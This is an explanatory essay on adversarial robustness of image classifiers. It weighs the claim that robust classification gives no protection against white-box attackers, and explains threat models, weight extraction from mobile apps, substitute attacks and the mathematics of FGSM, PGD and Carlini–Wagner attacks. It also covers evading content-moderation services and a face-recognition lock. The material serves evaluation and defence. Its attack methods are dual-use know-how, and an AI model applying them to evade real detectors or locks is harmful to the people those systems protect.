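# Robust classification against an attacker who knows the model

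## The claim that robustness gives no protection, and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as photographs by the animal they show, emails as spam or legitimate, or files as harmful or harmless. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. A well-documented weakness of these networks is that someone who can alter the input can often change the label with an alteration too small for a person to see. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the problem to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an efficient way to compute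 adversarial examples, and research on attacks and defences has grown quickly since.

A robust classifier is one trained or built to keep giving the right label after such tampering. Researchers disagree about how much protection it gives against an attacker who knows the model fully. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a long review of the field, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) argue that it gives none unless a person is looking at the inputs. Their argument is short, but its conclusion depends on several terms that have technical meanings.

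### A classifier, its scores and its loss

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The classifier therefore receives a picture x as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

From those numbers the network computes ten scores, one score F_j(x) for each class j, and returns the label C(x), which is the class with the highest score. This rule divides the space of all possible pictures into ten regions. The regions meet at decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest score. An attack on a picture of a cat moves the picture across a boundary into another region.

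Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the scores are, usually the cross-entropy loss. This converts the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For example, suppose there are only three classes and a cat picture scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The probability of "cat" is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If an attacker changes the picture so that the scores become 2, 3 and 0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35, and the classifier returns "dog".

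Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes a picture to raise the loss. The loss can rise somewhat before the label changes. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their definition of robustness on this connection between loss and label. If the loss stays small for every change the attacker is allowed to make, none of those changes can fool the network.

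### Perturbations and budgets

The change that the attacker adds to the picture is the perturbation, δ. It is also a list of 3,072 numbers, and the classifier receives x + δ. Saying how large a perturbation is requires a norm, and two are in common use:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The two norms can rank the same changes very differently. Changing each of the picture's 3,072 values by 8 gives an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 255, which gives an ℓ∞ size of 255 and an ℓ2 size of about 442. The two changes are almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm.

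Scale often causes confusion, because many researchers divide all pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The same ℓ∞ size of 8 then becomes 8/255, or 0.031, and the largest ℓ2 size it permits is 1.74. A size given only as "8" or "0.03" is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the range of pixel values.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that an evaluation allows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) reason that a small enough change does not alter what a picture shows, so it should not alter the label either. They acknowledge that such limits match real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, has no reason to keep changes to a file small as long as the file still does its damage. The budget is still useful because it makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute.

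### Attackers and accuracies

An untargeted attack on the cat picture succeeds if the classifier returns anything except "cat". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one class that the attacker chose in advance, such as "truck". Miller and colleagues consider targeted attacks more damaging, since the attacker usually wants something specific, such as admission to a building.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. Such an attacker has the weights and can therefore calculate exactly how the loss responds to a small change in each of the 3,072 values. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge, and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Attacks between these two are called grey-box. A black-box attacker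 can train a substitute classifier on the observed outputs, attack the substitute, and hope that the result also works on the real one. When Miller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, over 80% of the untargeted attacks also worked on the real classifier but only 56% of the targeted ones did, so how robust a classifier appears can depend a good deal on the attacker's goal.

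Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed pictures computed against it as training proceeds, clean accuracy was 87.3%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps and returns to the budget after each one. The network and budget were the same and only the attack was stronger, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

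### Labelling a tampered input or flagging it

A defender can respond to tampering in two ways. One is robust classification, which aims to label the tampered picture as if nobody had touched it. The other is a detector, which flags or rejects suspicious inputs.

Miller and colleagues favour detection, partly because it allows a response to the attack. A self-driving car that detects an attack on its cameras can pull over and wait for instructions. A clinic can repeat a doctored scan, which is better than making a correct diagnosis from it. A robust classifier that labels the input correctly but raises no alarm leaves everyone unaware of the attack. Some altered inputs also no longer have a correct label. The review reproduces handwritten digits from one early attack, some so speckled that a human reader could not be sure whether they are a 5, a 3 or an 8. The proper answer for those would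 be "don't know".

They also consider who benefits from a correct label. An attacker can either alter a digital input that an honest party sends or send the input himself. They argue that somebody wants the true label in the first case, but that it is of no legitimate use to anyone in the second. This is too strong, because spam filters and malware scanners routinely receive inputs from attackers, and the owner of a machine needs a disguised malicious file to be labeled "malicious". Their point does hold for systems such as an identity check, where the defender would rather reject an impostor than identify the face under the disguise. The distinction between honest and hostile senders is still useful, and it affects how useful a given robust accuracy is.

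### The argument

Miller and colleagues make the claim about robust classifiers almost in passing, as a comparison in their discussion of detectors. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had demanded that anyone who proposes a detector show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. Miller and colleagues think this white-box standard is unrealistic for detectors. The argument is set out in steps below, with its assumptions made explicit.

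1. The attacker knows the classifier completely, and so can nearly always compute a perturbation that yields the class the attacker wants.
2. Robustness only makes that perturbation larger.
3. A larger perturbation matters only if somebody notices it.
4. Human monitoring may be infrequent or absent.
5. Robust classification alone therefore gives no protection against a white-box attacker.

Miller and colleagues' original conclusion is conditional. They call human monitoring the robust classifier's only safety net, and write that robust classification "offers *no* protection against white box attacks" when that monitoring cannot be relied on. In the same passage they write that the attacker succeeds "nearly always", but in a footnote elsewhere in the review they make the stronger claim that a change to a target class is "guaranteed" when the decision rule is known. Neither statement includes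 a budget.

The conclusion that robustness gives no protection depends on human detection being the only limit on large perturbations, but there are often others. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has disguised it, and an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can alter only the sign's surface. Such constraints limit the perturbation even when nobody is watching, so a classifier that is robust up to that limit will stop the attack without a human observer.

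"No protection" is also a harsher standard than the one the same authors apply to detectors. They give a detector credit for making a white-box attacker work harder, even when some attacks still succeed. A robust classifier also makes the attacker work harder, because it forces the attacker to find larger perturbations and to give up on pictures for which no perturbation within reach works.

### What a budget does to the attacker's success

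Without a budget, the premise that the attacker can produce any desired class is true but uninformative. Take the cat picture x and any picture z that the classifier labels "truck", and let the perturbation be δ = z − x. Then x + δ = z, so the classifier returns "truck". The attacker needs only a subtraction, not the model's weights. This works against every classifier that ever returns "truck", including a perfect one, and it exposes no error, because the picture now shows a truck. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on restricting the attacker, because large changes that alter the meaning of an image trivially defeat any defence.

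A budget can also be too large for any classifier to be robust. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey picture only one label, so with ten equally common classes it will be right at most 10% of the time. They were commenting on an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, on values from 0 to 1. The reported accuracy could exceed the 10% limit because the defence had been tested only with the single-step attack.

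So at a budget of zero the attacker can do nothing, and at half the range the classifier is helpless. What happens in between differs from one classifier to the next, and from one picture to the next. For a picture x and a target class t, let

r_t(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which C(x + δ) = t.

Given a budget ε, the premise that the attacker nearly always succeeds means that r_t(x) ≤ ε for nearly every picture. The premise that robustness only makes the perturbation larger means that robust training raises r_t(x), but not above ε. Robust accuracy against a perfect attack would be the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose smallest distance to any wrong class exceeds ε.

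These distances can rarely be computed for a large network, as Carlini and colleagues note, so evaluators approximate them by attacking the network. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 5, then r_t(x) is at most 5, but a failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail.

Miller and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on this, although they used it to argue for detectors. They took two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry's group had trained, one conventionally and one adversarially, and attacked both with PGD at a range of strengths, using knowledge of the weights. The adversarially trained network kept clearly more of its accuracy under attack. However, its clean accuracy was about 10 points lower, and once the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation passed 8, it labelled fewer than half of the attacked pictures correctly. This agrees well with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had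 measured at a perturbation size of 8.

An ℓ∞ size of 8 is about 3% of the range of each value. A change that small brings a state-of-the-art robust network below 50% accuracy, which is a poor result for anybody who hoped to rely on it. But the result does not support "nearly always", because an attacker with complete knowledge of the network still failed on close to half of the pictures at that budget. An attacker who needed one particular class could expect to fail more often, since the figure counts every wrong label as a success.

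How reassuring this is depends on who sends the picture. If an honest party sends it and the attacker intercepts it, the attacker has to work with that one picture, and a robust accuracy near 50% means that the attack will fail about half the time. An attacker who sends the picture can use the weights to try the attack on many pictures in private, then submit one that the classifier mislabels. An average over test pictures greatly overstates the protection against this attacker, and the conclusion that Miller and colleagues draw is close to right even with a budget in force.

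### The premises that need testing

The claim that the attacker will almost certainly succeed has to be tested on each classifier, with a perturbation budget that fits the use and an attack strong enough that its failure is evidence of robustness. The premise that the attacker only needs a larger perturbation also needs checking. A network made robust to faint changes to every pixel may be no harder to fool with another kind of change, in which case robustness hasn't made the attacker's task any harder. For some pictures, it may also be possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, which gives the defender a guaranteed minimum to compare with the attacker's limits.

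When no person is looking, the system around the classifier determines whether a large perturbation hinders the attacker. Miller and colleagues themselves hold that an automatic detector catches large perturbations more easily than small ones.

How often people review a classifier's decisions depends on the deployment, and laboratory tests can't determine it. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. Human monitoring therefore exists in practice, but here it covers only the uncertain cases, so analysts don't see attacks that produce a confident wrong answer.

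## Deciding what the attacker knows and may change

Robust accuracy holds only for the kind of attacker the evaluator assumed. Carlini and colleagues call the description of that attacker a threat model, which consists of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The argument that robustness gives no protection also depends on who sees the input, because its premise is that a human observer is the only obstacle to a large perturbation.

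### What an evaluation has to fix

The attacker's goal determines which errors matter. The owner of a malware scanner worries about malicious files that pass as harmless, but may not care if somebody disguises a harmless file as malicious. Robust accuracy averaged over both kinds of file is therefore a poor measure of how many malicious files get through.

The attacker's capabilities are what he can alter and by how much. Most research assumes that he can set every number the classifier receives, which is realistic for an image file uploaded to a website. This assumption is unrealistic for a road sign, because he can paint the sign but cannot control the camera or the weather. A malware author can edit a program but may struggle to work out how his edits change the numbers the classifier computes from it.

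A robustness evaluation normally lets the attacker read the classifier's weights but not change them, because robust training doesn't help against an attacker who can rewrite them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI models that run on phones, separates attackers who control the input from those who get hold of the model file and those who interfere with the model as it runs. Someone with the model file can rewrite the weights and repackage the app. The review gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser altered to misbehave whenever a prepared marking appears on a sign.

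An attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the perturbation limit stated in the claim. Suppose a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5 on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attack with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 does not refute this claim, since its ℓ2 size may be as large as 5.5. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example and add that such an attack is still useful research because it may show that the defence has limited practical value.

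Human observers can limit how much an attacker perturbs an input. A guard or an analyst may notice the perturbation and step in. Some attacks also need a human audience, so the attacker's own purpose limits the perturbation. A phishing page still has to convince its victim, and a banned picture is worthless to the person posting it if viewers cannot make it out.

### How attackers obtain the weights

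An attacker can get full knowledge of a classifier in several ways, the easiest of which is to download it. App developers can adapt a trained network from a public repository instead of training a new one. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling neural networks, describes an earlier grey-box attack that compared the models inside Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub, one such repository. An attacker who finds a match has the exact weights of a model closely related to the target.

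An app that classifies pictures without an internet connection must include its classifier. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores to find out how well developers protect their models. They unpacked each app, searched it for machine-learning libraries and model files, and treated highly random bytes in a model file as a sign of encryption. Of the 1,468 apps that ran a model on the phone, 602 (41%) stored it unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app had the weights.

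Encryption was a weak obstacle too. A phone has to decrypt a model to run it, so Sun and colleagues ran protected apps and searched the memory for the decrypted version. This method, which they call unsophisticated, worked for 66% of the protected apps they tried. Because different apps often use the same supplier's model, the 18 distinct models they recovered affected 347 apps. The extracted models included ones for face recognition, malware detection and liveness detection, which checks that a camera is filming a live person, not a photograph.

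A newer study, *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), covered about 210,000 Android apps and had an extraction rate of 48.81% over all models, or 33.83% over unique ones, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026). The figures do not show a trend because the older study counted apps and the newer one counted models. In both studies, a large share of models was open to extraction.

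An attacker who has the model file may still not have a working attack. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) examined 245 models from 62,583 apps and found that existing attack algorithms could directly attack only 6.53% of them. The researchers' own adaptations raised this to 47.35%. One obstacle is that white-box attacks usually need the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. Tsiatsikas and colleagues explain that mobile formats such as TensorFlow Lite leave out what is needed to compute it. Huang and colleagues list two attacks that get around this by reconstructing the missing gradients.

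A model on a company's own server is harder to reach, because an intruder or an employee would have to copy it. Someone with physical access to a device, or with software running on it, can also learn about a model by timing the hardware. In one experiment that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, timings from a phone's graphics chip identified a network's architecture with 97.2% accuracy, even after the developers had disguised the names of its operations. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights is a grey-box attacker, and still needs a way to make up for the missing weights.

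### Attacking through a substitute

In the substitute attack that Miller and colleagues tested, the attacker trains a substitute network on a small set of labelled pictures. He then shifts each picture a short step in the direction that most changes the substitute's confidence, and sends the shifted pictures to the real classifier. He adds these pictures and the classifier's outputs to his training set, retrains the substitute, and repeats. Each round moves the new pictures closer to the real classifier's decision boundaries, where he most needs its outputs.

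In a CIFAR-100 test, the attacker's substitute model had 8 layers and the real classifier had more. The pictures were altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that puts a chosen class ahead of all the others. Targeted attacks succeeded 56% of the time, and untargeted attacks over 80%. If the real classifier's errors had fallen at random among the 99 wrong classes, only about 1% of them would have matched the attacker's choice. The substitute therefore gave the attacker much of the information he needed.

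Transfer can also work poorly. In another experiment by Miller and colleagues, on CIFAR-10, the attacker started with 280 pictures and sent 4,480 queries in the largest round, but neither the substitute's accuracy nor the success of the attacks became very high. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that transfer weakens when the substitute has different training data or architecture from the target, as it usually would in practice. The CIFAR-100 test involved no robust training, so its rates of 56% and 80% don't measure transfer to robust classifiers.

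### Sending the input or intercepting it

Two attackers with the same knowledge can have very different chances if their inputs come from different sources. Miller and colleagues distinguish attackers by whether they originate the picture. An originator can pick a picture that suits his attack, and he knows what it shows. How much this choice raises his chances depends on the model's robust accuracy.

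An interceptor may not know the true class of the picture that arrives, although Miller and colleagues point out that attack research universally assumes he does. If the classifier already mislabels a picture of a dog as "cat", an interceptor who trusts that label and pushes the picture away from "cat" may push it into "dog" and correct the mistake. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group mislabels about one picture in eight without any attack.

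An interceptor who doesn't know the true class of a picture can still aim for the label "truck", and he fails to cause an error only if the picture really shows a truck. If he can look at the picture, he will usually recognise a cat or a dog. Not knowing the true class hurts him most if he attacks large numbers of pictures automatically, or if the pictures are medical scans that only an expert can read.

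Interception also requires access to the channel. Miller and colleagues note that standard encryption between sender and classifier would defeat it. They add that a correct label is useless if the attacker can alter it on its way back. A defender who encrypts both directions can therefore concentrate on attackers who originate the inputs themselves.

Physical attacks fit neither description, and Miller and colleagues leave them out of this analysis. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses the sign and the sticker's design, but other people's cameras take the pictures. The same sticker has to work from many distances and in different light, which is harder than fooling the classifier on a single known picture.

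### The dispute over the white-box attacker

Researchers disagree about whether attackers with full knowledge are common enough to plan for. Miller and colleagues argue that only a well-placed insider could provide full knowledge of both a classifier and its detector. They do not think a detector should have to stop an insider by itself, and would test such an attack against all of an organisation's safeguards, including limits on staff access and monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

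They do not make the same objection about the classifier because they find it plausible that an attacker knows it, since he can learn it by querying or train a similar one on good data of his own. They can therefore doubt white-box tests of detectors and still consistently claim that robust classification fails against a white-box attacker. Whether a defender can keep a detector secret is a separate question.

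Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradients. The 100 phishing pages in NIST's account come from their work, and those pages used tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade an anti-phishing detector without access to its workings. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their phishing expertise.

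The classifier is also rarely the only defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The final output combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker has trouble learning from it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real attackers cannot read the gradients of a network intrusion detection system, which is not designed for outsiders to query.

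The evidence that attackers avoid gradients has gaps. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a successful adversarial example can look like an ordinary mistake. The phishing pages came only from cases where the detector was uncertain. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the same pages, adds that nobody can be certain what methods the pages' makers used without asking them. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

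Alecci and colleagues provided better evidence that attackers do not need gradients. In July 2026, they tested three commercial services that screen images for harmful content. They applied seven simple edits that ordinary image software can make, none tailored to the services. A single fixed edit changed the decision to "safe" for between 1% and 44% of the images a service had originally flagged, depending on the edit and the service. With an adjustable edit, the rate exceeded 30% on all three services while the image kept much of its structure.

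This supports the view that real attackers can rely on methods that take little effort, at least for these services and test images. Evaluators still have reason to run white-box tests, because a service that fails against untailored edits is unlikely to do better against someone who has its weights. The study also shows why evaluators have to consider an attacker's knowledge and capability separately. The edits required no knowledge of the services, but some change pixel values by far more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Measuring robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 would reveal little about robustness to those larger edits, even if the attacker in the evaluation had full knowledge of the model.

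Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 and cryptographers still follow. It holds that a defence should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as an encryption key. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying. A model's weights meet neither condition well. Replacing them means training again, and the old perturbations may still fool the new network because they often transfer. An attacker may not be able to recover the weights by querying, but he can build a substitute that is good enough for designing attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks on seven defences, sets a somewhat weaker requirement, that a credible threat model should let the attacker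 know at least the architecture and training algorithm and let him send queries.

Another reason to assume a white-box attacker is that an attacker who knows more can do everything that one who knows less can do. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within a budget therefore also withstands every black-box attack within it, but the reverse does not follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could search in much the same way as one with them, by trying random changes and keeping the best.

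Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how likely an attack is with whether it would succeed. Likelihood should guide spending, and on likelihood the sceptics have a good case. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics staged some well-known "real-world" attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to carry them out. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But to judge whether a robust classifier would withstand a competent attacker, however unlikely one is, the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows the weights, unless the classifier runs on a well-guarded server and outsiders can learn little from its answers.

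### A threat statement for a door lock

An imaginary lock on an office door opens when its camera recognises an employee. Its classifier runs on a chip inside the lock and has 21 classes, one for each of 20 employees and one for "stranger". The owner could describe the threat as follows.

| Choice | For this lock |
|---|---|
| Goal | A stranger receives any of the 20 employee labels |
| Input | The attacker's own face in front of the camera |
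| Knowledge | All the weights, and photographs of the 20 employees |
| May alter | The colours and pattern of his glasses frames, by any amount |
| May not alter | The rest of the scene, the camera or the weights |
| Attempts | Five per night |
| Observer | None at night |
| Claim to test | At most one stranger in 100 gets in |

The assumption about what the attacker knows is realistic, because he can buy the same lock and extract the model, and the company's website may show him the staff. He can also design and test the frames on his own copy without using any of the five attempts allowed at the door.

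For a stranger, every wrong label is an employee's name, so the untargeted success rate is the right measure. He only has to change x, the picture of his undisguised face, by the smallest of the 20 distances r_t(x) defined earlier. If the door opened only for the director, the stranger would have to change x by the distance to the director's class, and the targeted success rate would be the right measure.

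The frames cover a small part of the picture, but the attacker can change a value there by up to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows changes to the whole picture but limits each one to 8, so a robust accuracy published for that budget doesn't test the owner's claim. The evaluator has to search for the most effective pattern on the frames and check that it still works when the wearer moves his head or the light changes.

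The statement leaves out a simpler attack, holding up a photograph of an employee. Even a perfectly robust classifier would recognise the employee and open the door, so the lock also needs liveness detection. An attacker who taps the cable between the camera and the chip is an interceptor, and could alter every pixel. But because nobody is watching, he doesn't need a perturbation and can play back a recording of an employee instead. The owner would have to secure the cable to stop him.

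## Computing a perturbation that produces a chosen class

To make the model classify a cat picture as a truck, a white-box attacker has to choose a change for each of the picture's 3,072 values. He cannot try every combination, but he knows the weights, so he can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, and use it to adjust all the values at once.

If the gradient's entry for some value is 2, raising that value by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. A negative entry means that raising the value lowers the loss. Training software computes a similar gradient for the weights by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's arithmetic. The attacker continues backpropagation as far as the pixels. Each gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

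### The best attack on a linear classifier

The calculation is easiest to follow when the scores are linear. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the gap between the scores for "cat" and "truck" is

g(x) = F_cat(x) − F_truck(x) = w·x + b

where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂. "Cat" beats "truck" as long as the gap is positive. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move each value by at most ε, so he lowers the gap most by moving every value the full distance against the sign of its weight:

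δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ)

g(x + δ) = g(x) − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

No other perturbation within the budget does better, because every term already contributes as much as it can.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 and every weight has a size of 0.01. The sizes add up to 30.72, so the gap closes at ε = 0.5 / 30.72 = 0.0163, or 4.15/255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can lower the gap by 0.96, which puts "truck" well ahead of "cat". If the attacker didn't know the weights and moved each value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the gap would typically shift by only about 0.017. Knowing the signs of the weights makes a change of the same size about 55 times as effective.

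A more robust classifier might have the same gap but weights of size 0.004, which add up to 12.29. A budget of 8/255 lowers the gap by 0.39 and leaves 0.11, so "cat" still wins. The attack needs a budget of about 10.4/255 to succeed. Robustness raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, as Miller and colleagues assume. However, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 will fail even if he knows this classifier completely.

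The threshold is the gap divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. Dividing all the weights and b by ten would not change it, because the gap would shrink by the same factor. More inputs can lower it. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the weights were also 0.01 in size, changing each value by less than a tenth of one pixel level would close a gap of 0.5. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because many tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the score.

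For real images, the true threshold may be somewhat higher than the formula gives, because a value that is already 0 cannot go lower. Image files also store only whole levels, so an attacker who needs a change of 4.15 has to change some values by 4 and others by 5. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that rounding weakened their perturbations a little, and that adjusting pixels one level at a time always corrected this.

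### One step and many steps

For a classifier that separates two classes with a single linear score, the formula above is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

In a deep network the gradient differs from one picture to the next. The attacker can still treat the network as if it were linear around x and take one full step:

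x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true class, and adding the step raises its loss. To reach a target class, the attacker computes the step from the target's loss and subtracts it, which lowers that loss. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, at the same budget of 0.25.

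However, the linear assumption is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its one-step adversarial example lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The gradient at the starting point can therefore become inaccurate long before the end of the step.

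PGD deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π replaces a picture outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π only clips pixel values. If a pixel value started at 100 and the budget is 8, Π turns anything above 108 into 108 and anything below 92 into 92. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its signs, and Π shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long.

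The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and the starting point determines which one PGD climbs. Attackers therefore run PGD from several random points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though isolated ones might exist.

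Restarts can matter more than this suggests. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. An outside evaluator combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and reduced it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. Two peaks with nearly the same loss can have different labels because they can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The stronger attack needs up to 100,000 gradients per picture, which is much more practical for an attacker targeting one picture than for an evaluator with a test set of 10,000.

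*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises both purely random starting points and giving every picture the same number of steps. Some pictures are misclassified quickly, while others are still classified correctly after 2,000 iterations, and the computing time spent on those would mostly be better used on easier pictures.

### A loss for a chosen class

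An attacker is free to use a loss other than cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven and preferred one now known as the margin loss:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} F_i(x′) − F_t(x′), 0 )

The margin loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t, or zero if the target's score is at least as high. In the earlier example with scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, the margin loss is 2 if the target is "dog" and 4 if it is "frog".

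Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the perturbation small. The attack repeats the search with different values of c and looks for the smallest one that still produces the target class. The size of the resulting perturbation is an estimate of r_t(x), the smallest distance to class t. On 1,000 MNIST test cases the attack reached the chosen class every time.

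With cross-entropy the attack also succeeded every time, but its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 4.35 for a randomly chosen target, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to how scores are converted into probabilities. On the path from the original picture to the adversarial one, the target's score rises almost in a straight line, while its probability stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. They report that the slope of a probability-based loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c works well at both points, because a value large enough to start the search later gives too little weight to the size of the perturbation.

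This explanation fits a loss computed directly from the probability better than it fits cross-entropy, which already has a steep slope when the target class is unlikely. A simpler explanation also applies to cross-entropy, which keeps decreasing as the probability of "truck" rises, even after the label has changed. The margin loss is zero by then, so the rest of the optimization can go toward making the perturbation smaller.

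PGD can estimate the same distance when repeated with different budgets. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues describe a line search followed by a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack works. At each budget ε, they took 20 steps of size 0.15ε. Repeating this for many pictures shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows, which is more informative than accuracy at one budget.

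### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

An untargeted attack only has to cover the smallest of the distances r_t(x), while a targeted attack has to reach one particular class. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A targeted attack may therefore need a perturbation about three times as large as an untargeted one.

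The best way to run an untargeted test is to run a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain this with an image that consists of a single number and has true class 0. Moving the number to the right raises the score of class 1, but never enough for class 1 to win within the allowed perturbation, while moving it to the left lets class 2 win.

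An ordinary untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class is closer to being predicted. If it starts in the right half of the allowed range, it moves towards class 1 and stops at the edge without succeeding. With random starting points it fails half the time, so the probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Making one attempt towards each wrong class always produces a success.

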